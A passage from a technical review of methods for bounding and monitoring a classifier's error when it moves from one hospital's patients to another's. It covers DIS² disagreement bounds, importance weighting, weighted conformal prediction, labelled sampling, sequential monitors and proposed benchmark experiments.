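The factor of 4 comes from the greater influence of A's records. A record from A can raise the total (if the network is wrong and the critic agrees with it) or lower it (if the network is right and the critic disagrees), while a record from B can only raise it.

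For 10,000 records from A, 2,000 from B and δ = 1%, the margin is √(18,000 × 4.605 / 40,000,000) = 0.0455, or about 4.6 percentage points. But the hospitals also need records for training, and if A holds out 5,000 and B holds out 1,000, the margin rises to 6.4 points. With only 50 held-out records from B, it rises to about 22 points, so DIS² cannot replace the Detectron on very small samples.

Suppose the network errs on 8% of A's held-out patients, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of A's patients and 20% of B's. The discrepancy is 17 points. Adding this and the margin of 6.4 points to the 8% error gives a bound of about 31% on the error at B.

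### What the assumption replaces

The localized discrepancy is the largest discrepancy that any rule in a class achieves. The Chow test gives an upper bound on it, but a trained critic gives only a lower bound. If a trained critic achieves a discrepancy of 17 points, the maximum is at least 17 points but could be 40. Rosenfeld and Garg consider it intractable to find the critic with the largest discrepancy, even among linear critics.

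| | Chow test | DIS² |
|---|---|---|
| A's inputs | Must follow the assumed distribution | May follow any distribution |
| Computation | Averages of very many polynomial terms | Ordinary training of a linear layer |
| Worst critic | Proof that no rule in the class exceeds a small discrepancy | Assumption that the trained critic is bad enough |
| True labelling rule | Its distance from the class enters the bound through λ | It must do no more harm than the critic |
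| Result | Acceptance or rejection | An error bound for every target population |

As Rosenfeld and Garg point out, the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error, so the theorem provides little independent evidence that the error at B is below 31%. But it does let people reason about that error by asking whether a simple rule that fits A's labels could be worse for the classifier than this critic.

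If critics could follow any rule, the worst one would disagree with the network exactly on the kinds of patients more common at B than at A. Its discrepancy would equal the total variation distance between the hospitals. No true labelling could have a larger discrepancy, so the bound would always hold, but it would be close to 100% for very different populations. Restricting the critics lowers the bound but makes it more likely that the true labelling has a larger discrepancy than any critic, in which case the bound could fail.

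Critics that use only logits are more restricted than critics that use features. For a yes-or-no prediction, the logits amount to little more than one risk score, so a linear critic that uses only them can hardly do more than move the cut-off. It could not single out patients with low blood pressure, for example. Hospital B should therefore give its critics the features.

### How often the bound held

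Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, including photographs of objects, satellite images and the Camelyon17 tissue images. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with methods that also use unlabelled target images. They compared DIS² with four estimates based on confidence, the probability that a network gives to its own predicted label:

- Average confidence takes the mean confidence at B as the accuracy there.
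- Difference of confidences takes the measured error at A and adds the fall in mean confidence from A to B.
- Average thresholded confidence finds the cut-off at which the share of A's patients with lower confidence equals the error at A. It then takes the share of B's patients below that cut-off as the error at B.
- Confidence optimal transport measures the smallest overall change that would turn the probabilities predicted at B into the labels recorded at A.

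The table gives the validity rate, which is the share of shifts on which the predicted error was at least as large as the true error. It also gives the average gap between the predicted and true errors, in percentage points. Results for domain-adversarial networks, whose training makes the features of the two populations look alike, are shown separately.

| Method | Valid, other networks | Gap | Valid, domain-adversarial | Gap |
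|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 | 2% | 10.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.5 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30% | 6.7 | 18% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 6.9 | 18% | 8.1 |
| DIS² with features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| DIS² with logits | 99% | 15.0 | 75% | 9.4 |
| DIS² with logits, no sampling margin | 76% | 8.3 | 42% | 6.4 |

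The confidence-based estimates of error were too low on at least 70% of shifts, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too low on about half. They are therefore systematically optimistic, and became more so as the true accuracy fell. The DIS² bounds were almost always valid on networks without domain-adversarial training, but were 15 or 28 points from the true error on average.

The comparison is closer if the other methods also get a safety margin. Rosenfeld and Garg used all but one of the datasets to learn a constant to add to each estimate, then tested it on the remaining one. With a target of 95%, average thresholded confidence was valid 94.4% of the time and had the same average gap as DIS² with logits. Optimal transport had the same validity and a slightly smaller gap, 14 points. But when these two methods' padded estimates were too low, they missed by an average of 9 and 7 points respectively,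 compared with 0.1 points for DIS². The padding also requires labelled examples of other shifts, which a hospital may not have.

The DIS² bounds are valid partly because they include a sampling margin. Without it, 24% of the bounds were too low, by 7 points on average. Adding the margin corrected nearly all of these, so it must have been large in those cases, and the margin is large only when the sample is small. Some target sets had as few as 68 images, for which the margin is at least 18 points. We therefore cannot tell from the validity rates whether chance or a false assumption made the bounds too low.

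Rosenfeld and Garg had a reason to expect the drop to 75% on domain-adversarial networks. Any critic can be used to guess which hospital a patient comes from, by guessing B when the critic and the network disagree and A when they agree. If the two hospitals are equally likely, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, or 58.5% for a discrepancy of 17 points. Domain-adversarial training penalises features that make such guesses possible, so it pushes down the discrepancy of every critic, but it does not necessarily reduce the network's real errors at B. B should therefore ask how A trained its network before relying on DIS².

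### Losses that miss the worst critic

The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot maximise it directly and instead minimises a smooth loss. The loss is Bayes consistent if, with unlimited data and unrestricted critics, minimising it always finds the largest discrepancy. In December 2025, Marchant and colleagues proved that neither the Detectron's loss nor the DIS² loss is Bayes consistent with more than two classes, so minimising either can miss the worst critic.

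Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of image is twice as common in the target population as in the training population. The worst critic disagrees with the network about these images, because doing so adds more disagreement on the target data than on the training data. With both populations weighted equally, however, the Detectron's loss is smallest when the critic gives the network's label a probability of one third and each of the other nine labels about 7%. The network's label is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the network. It would disagree only about images more than nine times as common in the target population as in the training population. For the DIS² loss, the threshold is 1.8 times. With two classes, both losses have the correct threshold of 1, so the flaw does not affect a yes-or-no prediction at hospital B.

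Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the network's label. This loss does not force the critic to spread the remaining probability evenly. Their proof that it is Bayes consistent has a gap when there are more than two classes. Suppose there are three classes and a kind of image is 1.5 times as common in the target population as in the source population. The loss is smallest at p = 40%, however the critic divides the other 60%. If the critic gives 30% to each of the other two labels, it still agrees with the network, although the worst critic would disagree. Counting every p below 50% as a disagreement would close the gap.

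The new loss nevertheless did better in experiments. It found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. On domain-adversarial networks, it reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. It also improved the Detectron on a five-class version of the heart data. With ten patients, the probability that a shifted sample scored higher than an unshifted one rose from 0.82 to 0.91. However, for small δ, the bounds from both the old and new DIS² losses failed more often than δ allows.

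Larger discrepancies make the bound safer but looser. In a separate experiment on networks that Marchant and colleagues trained themselves, the true errors on the CIFAR-100 and OfficeHome image datasets were between 25% and 62%. Every bound from the new loss was 100%, and the old loss gave bounds of 84% to 100%, which are hardly more useful.

The same experiment also tested the argument that nobody chooses the target data to make the classifier fail. The researchers altered up to half of the target images very slightly to raise the error while keeping the bound low. On CIFAR-10.1, altering half the images raised the error from 9% to 36%, while the bound stayed at about 29% with the new loss and about 20% with the old one. The new loss produced the fewest invalid bounds at every level of attack, but the number rose with the share of altered images. DIS² is therefore unsafe where someone might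 manipulate the inputs. The PQ learners that filter outliers keep their guarantee there, if A's inputs meet their assumptions.

### Discounting disagreement where the populations overlap

Marchant and colleagues worry that critics disagree with the network too little. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that DIS² critics disagreed more than necessary, which made the bound too loose. This happens because DIS² trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the network about any kind of patient that is common at both hospitals.

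Their remedy, ODD, uses a domain classifier to estimate the probability that a record comes from B rather than A. It multiplies each B record's disagreement loss by this probability, so patients who could equally well come from A count for less. ODD also assumes that, where the populations overlap, the network errs no more often at B than at A.

With logits and without domain-adversarial training, ODD reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but 6.6% of its bounds failed, compared with 1.1% for DIS². At δ = 1%, no more than about 1% should fail.

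The discount itself can make the bound too low. With two classes, equal weights and a perfect domain classifier, an unrestricted critic under ODD disagrees only about kinds of patient at least 1.6 times as common at B as at A. The worst critic would disagree about every kind of patient that is more common at B, so ODD suits estimating the error better than bounding it.

### How far "almost provable" goes

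The DIS² bound relies on one unproven assumption, that the critic is bad enough. Marchant and colleagues leave open how far a critic trained on a limited sample can fall short of the worst possible critic, even with a consistent loss. B therefore still has to make this assumption for a deep network.

Rosenfeld and Garg found that, during training, agreement between the critic and the network on A's records rose quickly and steadily to its maximum when the critic had enough freedom, but slowly and unevenly when it was too restricted. A score based on this pattern correlated roughly with how far the bound lay above the true error, so slow, uneven training is a reason to distrust a low bound.

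Labels from B can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. With 5,000 held-out records from A, 1,000 from B and δ = 1%, confirmation requires the measured error at B to be at least 10.5 percentage points below the sum of the error at A and the discrepancy. In the example that sum is 25%, so an error of 14.5% or less would confirm the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this check with δ set to one in a million, using only target sets of at least 500 images and networks without domain-adversarial training. It confirmed the assumption for 56% of shifts with features and 26% with logits, and was inconclusive for the rest.

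Chance in the outcomes is a problem mainly when the probabilities for a given record differ between the two hospitals. If patients with identical records can have different outcomes, but the probabilities are the same at both hospitals, a sufficiently flexible critic can still make the model look at least as bad as the true outcomes do. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises existing theories for assuming one fixed label per input, and allows the label probabilities to differ between populations.

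Mishra and Liu show that the bound needs an extra term for the joint error λ if the labelling rule differs between the hospitals. A λ of 10% would raise the bound from 31% to 41%, but both DIS² and ODD set λ to zero in practice. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that methods that output a set of plausible labels also need labelled target cases if inputs and labels can both change without restriction.

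## Other methods with guarantees: reweighting, conformal prediction and target labels

Statisticians had ways to adapt a model to a new population long before TDS and PQ learning, and a team at hospital B would probably consider those first. Some of these methods reuse A's labels, while others need labels from B, though often fewer than people expect.

### Reweighting A's patients

Suppose that 10% of A's patients are over 70, compared with half of B's, and that the hospitals differ in no other way. The classifier misclassifies 4% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones, so its error rate at A is 5.6%. By giving older patients more weight, B can work out from A's records alone that its own error rate will be 12%.

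This method, importance weighting, gives each of A's patients the weight w(x) = p_B(x)/p_A(x), called the density ratio, which is how many times as common such patients are at B as at A. In the example it is 5 for older patients and 0.56 for younger ones. Under covariate shift, err(h; B) equals the average over A's patients of a loss that is w(x) if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. Training can also minimise this weighted average instead of the ordinary error.

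The weighted average depends heavily on the few patients with large weights. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure the loss by the effective sample size, which they express as a share of the n records:

(Σw)² / (n · Σw²).

In the example the share is 36%, so 2,000 held-out records from A are worth about 720 from B.

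They also proved that, in the population as a whole, adding measurements can never raise this share. For uncorrelated Gaussian measurements whose means at B each differ by half a standard deviation, the share is 78% with one measurement and 0.7% with 20, which leaves about 13 of the 2,000 records. If the means differ by only 0.1 standard deviations, the share with 20 measurements is still 82%. That same shift added 35 percentage points to the tolerant TDS learner's bound, so shift harms weighting much less when the populations are close and B knows the weights.

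For a classifier chosen in advance, the 2,000 records would give B's error in the age example to within about 3 points. Guarantees are far weaker when the weighted data are also used to choose the classifier. Maia Polo and Vicente adapt a bound from earlier work, and for a halfspace trained on all 10,000 records, it guarantees only that the true error is at most 86 points above the weighted error.

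Weighting fails when B has patients with no counterpart at A, because reweighting A's records cannot represent them. The effective sample size may not reveal this. Suppose 3% of B's patients are on dialysis, compared with one in 100,000 at A. A's 10,000 records then most likely include no dialysis patients, so every weight is about 0.97 and the effective sample size is calculated as 100% of A's records. The true share is about 1%. B should therefore also calculate weights for its own patients, since very large weights would reveal patients who are rare or missing at A.

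In practice nobody knows the density ratio, so it has to be estimated. The usual approach is to train a domain classifier, as ODD does, and convert its probability p that a record comes from B into the ratio p/(1 − p). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes either that the ratio has a known upper bound or that the user knows it exactly. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) warns that if the estimated weights have a long tail, a few of A's records dominate the average and the effective sample size falls sharply.

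### When A has labels for only some patients

If a complication shows up only in a blood test, A has labels only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends weighting to this case. Let π(x) be the chance that a patient of A with measurements x has a label. Multiplying each labelled patient's weight by 1/π(x) makes that patient stand in for similar patients without labels.

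Their estimator combines these weights with a model that predicts the classifier's error for each kind of patient. It averages the model's predictions over B's patients, then adds a correction from A's labelled ones. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the fitted models, so moderately inaccurate models can still give a good estimate. With large samples, the method also gives a valid confidence interval for the error at B, on four assumptions:

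- Among A's patients with the same measurements, those with and without labels have the same risk.
- The same measurements carry the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at A had some chance of getting a label.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at B than at A.

We cannot directly test either of the first two assumptions with the data. The first fails if a doctor orders the test because a patient looks ill in a way that the 20 measurements do not capture.

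Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on intensive-care records, with one hospital as the source and three others as targets. On simulated outcomes, where they knew the true error, it had the least bias at all three targets. They didn't know the true error for real blood tests, but ignoring the shift gave much lower error estimates for one heart marker at two of the target hospitals. When they violated either of the first two assumptions in simulations, every estimator they tested became increasingly biased.

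### Sets of labels instead of single answers

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted it to a new population by adding weights. For a yes-or-no label it could work as follows:

1. Hold back some of A's labelled patients. Give each a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label.
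2. Weight each score by w(x). Add the new patient's own weight, with an infinite score.
3. Find the threshold at or below which 90% of the total weight lies.
4. Output every label whose score for the new patient is at most the threshold.

If B knows the density ratio, the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, for any model and any distribution of A's inputs. For a patient unlike anyone at A, the set contains both labels. With 2,000 held-back patients of average weight 1, this happens when the patient's weight exceeds about 222, because it is then more than a tenth of the total weight.

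A set with both labels is in effect an abstention, so B must again divide the error rate by the share of patients who get a definite answer. If 40% of B's patients get both labels, up to one in six definite answers could be wrong.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with a shift created by resampling. At a target of 90%, unweighted prediction sets contained the true value 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. Using estimated weights instead of the true ones gave 91.0%. But the weights were easier to estimate than they would be for hospital records, because the data had only five features and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two estimation methods assumes.

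*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) reports a result of Lei and Candès that, with estimated weights, coverage falls by at most half the average error in the weights. If the weights are off by 0.2 on average, coverage could fall from 90% to 80%. B cannot measure that average error, so it does not know how far its coverage could fall. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how the method behaves in large samples when the weights are estimated.

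Even with perfect weights, the 90% is an average over all the calibration samples A might have drawn. Pournaderi points out that, without shift, the threshold a hospital gets is too low for about half of those samples. A stronger guarantee holds for most samples individually. With 2,000 calibration records, a target miss rate of 5% and a density ratio of at most 4, Pournaderi's formula limits the true miss rate to about 8.3% for 95% of samples. The paper's sharper bound shows that a high ratio matters less if few patients have it. In its example, a group makes up 0.05% of the training population and 1% of the target. Older bounds reduce the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 21, and the new bound by a factor of about five.

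### Labelling a random sample of B's patients

Everything so far relies on an unverified link between A's labels and B's. B can do without that link by choosing patients at random, finding out their true labels and counting the classifier's mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance, gives the number of labels needed to know the error to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

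n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 points requires about 740 labels, and a margin of 10 points requires about 185. These numbers don't depend on the number of measurements, the model or the shift.

If the classifier is wrong on 67 of 740 patients, its error at B is between 4% and 14%. An exact binomial calculation is just as valid and narrows this to between 7% and 11%. With only 185 patients and 17 mistakes, the same calculation puts the error between about 5% and 14%. By comparison, the DIS² example needed 1,000 unlabelled records and an unproven assumption to reach an upper bound of 31%. Of the proven TDS learners for noisy labels, the one that needed the fewest records still needed hundreds of millions.

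B's 2,000 current patients have no labels yet, but B's staff can look up what happened to patients treated in earlier years. If the 20 measurements are on file, B can run the classifier on a random sample of last year's patients. This assumes that B has not changed much in a year, which is a far weaker assumption than that B resembles A. The sample also reflects how B records complications.

This should be B's first choice, but it doesn't always work:

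- Some outcomes take many years. For ten-year survival, the patients with known outcomes had the treatments of a decade ago.
- Some patients never get a label. Say 148 of the 740 never had the necessary test, and the classifier is wrong on 53 of the rest. The error in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 27%, and narrowing that range takes assumptions like those of Ulichney and Coston.
- Privacy rules may keep the records inside B. B's staff can still count the mistakes and share only the total, so this is mainly a problem for an outsider who has to check the claim.
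- A vendor with 500 client hospitals would need 370,000 labels to check each of them to within 5 points.
- Small groups need samples of their own. The 740 patients would include about 22 on dialysis, which gives a margin of 29 points for that group. An acceptable average can hide a decline in such a group, as Dolin, Li and colleagues warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

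A labelled sample also does not fix a bad classifier or identify the patients on whom the classifier should abstain. The sample describes the population at one time, so a hospital whose patient population changes quickly has to keep collecting labels.

### Following the error as labels arrive

B could recompute its 95% interval every week and stop using the classifier once the interval lies wholly above an acceptable level. But each week brings another chance of a false alarm, and over the years one becomes very likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with bounds that hold at all times at once:

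1. Compute an upper bound on the error at A from held-out labels.
2. Each time a label arrives at B, update a lower bound on B's average error so far.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

The probability that this test ever raises a false alarm is at most δ, for any model and any shift, even if the population keeps changing. Unlike the Detectron and D3M, it responds only to mistakes. When the researchers distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, the only distortion that consistently set off the alarm was moving the digits sideways or up and down, which would hardly trouble a person.

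A weakness is that the average error so far includes patients seen before the error rose. If the error is 8% for the first 1,000 patients and then jumps to 20%, the average does not pass 13% until another 714 patients have been seen. Until then, a test with a tolerance of 5 points has nothing to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a variant that starts a new test at every patient. It guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ patients, so δ has to be tiny to keep false alarms rare.

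Labelling every patient may cost too much. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones. For example, a program that reads patient notes might judge the classifier wrong on 12% of 2,000 patients. If the program's figure is 3 percentage points too high on the patients whom staff also labelled, the corrected estimate is 9%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the program is, but with a bad program, staff must label just as many patients as without it. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to raise the same kind of alarm from inputs alone. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

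Inputs can instead help decide when to buy labels, but *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) shows why they should not be used for more than that. In a study of income prediction, the average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota, compared with 17.1% in California.

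Cao also proved limits on how quickly any such monitor can detect a harmful change. Suppose B tolerates an error of 13%, the true error jumps to 20%, and B allows a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 patients. Cao's leading term for the delay is then about 480 patients, even if B labels everyone. A monitor that normally labels one patient in 100, and uses only past labels to choose when to label more, can take about 100 patients longer. Letting a change in the inputs trigger full labelling can avoid this extra delay when the harmful change also shifts the inputs. But a harmless change can trigger it too, and in Cao's experiments the monitor then requested almost every label.

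### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Conformal martingales also control false alarms, however long the monitor runs. The monitor ranks each new patient's score among reference scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so no strategy for betting on the ranks makes money on average. The monitor raises an alarm when a bettor who started with one unit reaches 100, which happens with probability at most 1% if nothing has changed.

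The basic version raises an alarm at any change, including improvements. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ranks with weighted ones, like those in weighted conformal prediction, and re-estimates the weights as patients arrive. An alarm then means either that the labelling rule has changed or that the weights no longer describe the shift. On medical spending data, the weighted monitor adapted to a harmless shift that triggered an alarm in the unweighted one.

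WATCH needs labels from B as they arrive, and its false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are right. It may also raise no alarm when the classifier gets worse. If B's patients become older and the weights capture this, the prediction sets can grow enough to maintain coverage even though the classifier makes more mistakes.

On three datasets, WATCH needed 116 to 190 observations to detect a change in the labelling rule, while the error-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. Most of that difference disappears under the looser guarantee on the average time to a false alarm, where the delays were 102 to 156 and 111 to 193 observations, respectively. The martingale also has the easier task, because it tests for any change in the scores, not specifically a rise in error. The original paper's main theorem was wrong, and a later version added a missing condition,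 which the covariate-shift test in the experiments meets.

Other martingales monitor only the inputs, through a summary such as the model's confidence. If patients seen after a change join the reference group, later ones look normal and the evidence of the change fades. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoid this by using a fixed reference sample. When a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, Liu and colleagues' monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier monitors. They also proved that the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the shift. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) achieves delays of that order by restarting the bet from every past moment.

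The fixed sample limits how small a shift such a monitor can detect. With 2,000 reference patients and the simplest error band, Liu and colleagues' monitor cannot reliably detect a shift that moves the average patient from the 50th to the 53rd percentile.

### The methods side by side

The TDS and PQ rows are for noisy labels and the efficient learners.

| Method | What it needs | What it promises | What it leaves unchecked |
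|---|---|---|---|
| TDS learning | A's labels, B's inputs, and A's inputs in an assumed form | If it accepts, error at B of at most λ + ε at best | The size of λ, and whether A's inputs really have that form |
| PQ learning | The same | Few abstentions at A, and a limit on wrong answers at B that grows with λ | The same; it also sets no limit on abstentions at B |
| Importance weighting | A's labels, inputs from both hospitals, the density ratio | An unbiased estimate of the error at B, if the ratio is exact | Changes in the labelling rule, errors in the ratio |
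| Weighting with incomplete labels | The same, plus a model of who gets a label at A | A large-sample confidence interval for the error at B | Unrecorded reasons for labelling, changes in the labelling rule |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Held-back labels from A, the density ratio | Sets that contain the true label at the chosen rate, on average | Changes in the labelling rule, errors in the ratio |
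| Random labelled sample | 185 to 740 labels from B | The error at B to within 10 or 5 points, for any model and any shift | Later changes, small groups |
| Sequential error tracking | A continuing supply of labels from B | A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, under any shift | How long a harmful change goes unnoticed |
| WATCH | The same, plus estimated weights | The same limit, if the weights are right | Rises in error that the weights explain |
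| Martingale on inputs | A reference sample and B's inputs | A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm when the inputs have not changed | Whether a change does harm, and any change in the labelling rule |

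## Designing the experiments that would show practical value

Nobody appears to have run the efficient TDS and PQ learners on real data. Searches of arXiv up to December 2026 found no implementation of a TDS learner, a moment or Chow test, or the filtering algorithms, though an unpublished one may exist in a code repository. Hospital B therefore has proofs and worst-case sample sizes, but no record of how often the certificates are correct. Experiments could measure this, mostly with public data.

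### What researchers have run so far

In 2022, Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that nobody had tried most of the ideas behind PQ learning on real data. The closest attempts were their own method, Detectron, and a simplified version of URejectron, but neither has PQ learning's guarantee.

Anyone implementing the efficient learners must fill in some details that the papers don't specify. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester has four constants "to be tuned appropriately". *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* proves only that some sample size is large enough. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* gives explicit formulas for its cut-offs but is purely theoretical.

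The nearest thing to a working PQ learner handles control tasks instead of classification. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) to imitate an expert. They have the expert's actions in a training environment, but in the target environment they have only the situations the expert met. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, also trains a small set of other policies that fit the expert's recorded actions. The learned policy hands control to the expert when its actions differ too much from those of the other policies.

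They tested it in five simulated environments, with 30 demonstrations each. The target environments used a heavier pendulum, a harder mode of an Atari game, or a walking robot with 40% of its motor torque. They set the disagreement threshold using only the training environment, choosing the smallest value at which the policy handed over in at most 5 of 100 new episodes. The table shows the share of the gap between the unaided policy and the expert that the method closed.

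| Environment | Gap closed in the target environment | Handovers in the training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

A policy that handed over at the first step of every target episode would close the whole gap, so the middle column doesn't show how much the policy did itself. The paper acknowledges that a large shift can make the policy stop in nearly every episode. The 6.2% for Crazy Climber also shows that a threshold chosen on 100 episodes can miss its target on new ones.

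SeqRejectron clearly outperformed a randomly chosen committee in only one of the five environments, the pendulum task, where its committee left 0.2% of the gap open and the random one left 27%. In the other four, a random committee and a plain vote among the trained policies did about as well as SeqRejectron. Training the committee to disagree on target data made more difference for the walking robot, raising the share of the gap closed from 16% to 51%. The experiments used a handful of trained policies in place of the exact set of consistent ones, so the theorem does not cover the version that was run.

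### Stage 1: data that meet every assumption

A study of the efficient learners should begin with simulated patients, because the researchers then know the true rule, can calculate the error at B exactly, and can repeat each run thousands of times. They would draw A's inputs from a standard Gaussian, label them with a halfspace, and vary the number of measurements (say 5, 10, 20 and 50), the polynomial degree, the number of records, and how rare the complication is.

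The completeness half is easy to test. The experiment would draw B's patients from the same Gaussian and find how many records the learner needs to accept 95% of the time. Dividing the number of records the theorem requires by this number measures how much of the theoretical requirement comes from crude constants.

To test soundness, the study should include known traps, such as the population with matching moments and two thirds of its patients on the boundary. It should also have an optimiser search for target populations that the learner accepts but gets wrong. Finding one would refute a loosened threshold, but a failed search is weaker evidence that the threshold is sound, because the optimiser may have missed such a population.

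Some questions can be answered without running an experiment. For example, with 20 measurements and degree 4, Iterative Chow Filtering uses polynomials with 10,626 coefficients. A has only 10,000 records, so some polynomial is zero for all of A's patients but arbitrarily large for almost any other patient. The algorithm first removes patients with enormous polynomial values, so it would discard everyone at B, even if the hospitals were identical. Using degree 3, which has 1,771 coefficients, avoids this problem. A larger sample from A would also avoid it, and the extra records would not need labels.

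A different problem at this scale is that the margin used in the later steps gives no protection against chance. These steps discard patients beyond a cut-off when those patients' share at B is at least R times their share at A, plus the margin. For degree 2, R = 10 and ε = 10%, with the polynomials' average square limited to about 1, the published formula makes the margin less than one in a million, whereas a single patient is one in 2,000 of B's records. Stage 1 would have to find a margin large enough to protect against chance.

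Other constants can be used unchanged. One tester from Chandrasekaran and colleagues first rejects B if the average squared score in any direction exceeds 2. For 2,000 records of 20 measurements each, drawn from a standard Gaussian, the largest such average is about 1.2, so a hospital like A passes easily. If every mean at B differs from A's by 0.25 standard deviations, the largest average in the population rises to at least 2.25, and the check will usually reject B.

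*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) scaled down a theorem in a similar way. It concerns learners that should return the same rule when run again on fresh data. Its experiments used smaller samples than the theorem requires and scaled a threshold in proportion. With the larger samples tested, the learner returned the same rule in about 90% of repeat runs, compared with 20% to 30% for a standard method. However, soundness is harder to test than repeatability, which anyone can measure by running the learner twice.

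### Stage 2: breaking one assumption at a time

The second stage still uses simulation but gradually makes the data more like real records. For each departure from the original simulated data, the study should report how large it can get before the learner starts rejecting hospitals identical to A, and how large it can get before the learner starts accepting bad classifiers. If the rejections start at a smaller departure than the bad acceptances, the learner fails safely.

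| Departure | How to simulate it | What will probably break first |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails | Student's t-distributions with fewer and fewer degrees of freedom | Completeness of moment tests |
| Yes-or-no measurements | Cut some columns at a threshold | Completeness of moment tests |
| Nearly identical columns at A that differ at B | Raise the correlation between two columns at A towards 1 | Soundness of counting patients near the boundary |
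| Label noise | Reverse up to 10% of labels at both hospitals | Soundness of learners for clean labels |
| Features calculated differently at B | Change a unit or a rule for missing values | Depends on whether the change shows up in the inputs |

The first two predictions follow from the fourth moment, which is 3 for a standard Gaussian. When each variable is standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth moment is 9 for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, 8.1 for a yes-or-no diagnosis that one patient in ten has, and 1 for a fair coin flip. A degree-4 test against the Gaussian would reject all three, even if B were identical to A.

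An obvious repair is to compare B's moments with A's instead of the Gaussian's. That restores completeness, but the proof no longer ensures that sandwiching polynomials with a small gap exist. The study should run both versions, because a hospital would use the repaired one.

The last row of the table comes from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which separates changes in the population from changes in how a system computes its features. Modelling the two separately generally improved the paper's estimates of current performance. The replication package includes data for twelve tasks from TableShift, one of the benchmarks needed for the third stage.

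### Stage 3: real sites

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with at least 1,000 records and a built-in shift. Seven are medical, and on those a well-tuned model lost 3.4 to 6.3 percentage points of accuracy. These seven split patients by attributes such as insurance type, race or length of stay, and none compares hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets, mostly of images and text, including the Camelyon17 tissue images.

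Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built WhyShift from five datasets on US census records and traffic, and recorded the kind of shift in each comparison. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used three census datasets to compare every pair of 51 US regions in both directions.

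For hospitals, the main public source is eICU, a database of intensive-care records. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes it as a rare public dataset that covers multiple institutions. The paper also cites work in which several leading methods for handling shift failed to improve mortality prediction across eICU's hospitals.

| Benchmark | Size | What changes | Main limitation |
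|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 15 tasks | Schools, regions, insurance types and others | Every task loses accuracy |
| WhyShift | 5 datasets, 7 selected shifts | States, cities, years, age groups | No clinical records |
| Census pairs of Zeng and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.6 million records per dataset, 7,650 pairs | 51 US regions | The pairs share regions |
| Camelyon17 | About 450,000 image patches | 5 hospitals | Very few hospitals |
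| eICU | Over 200,000 admissions | About 200 hospitals | About 1,000 admissions per hospital |

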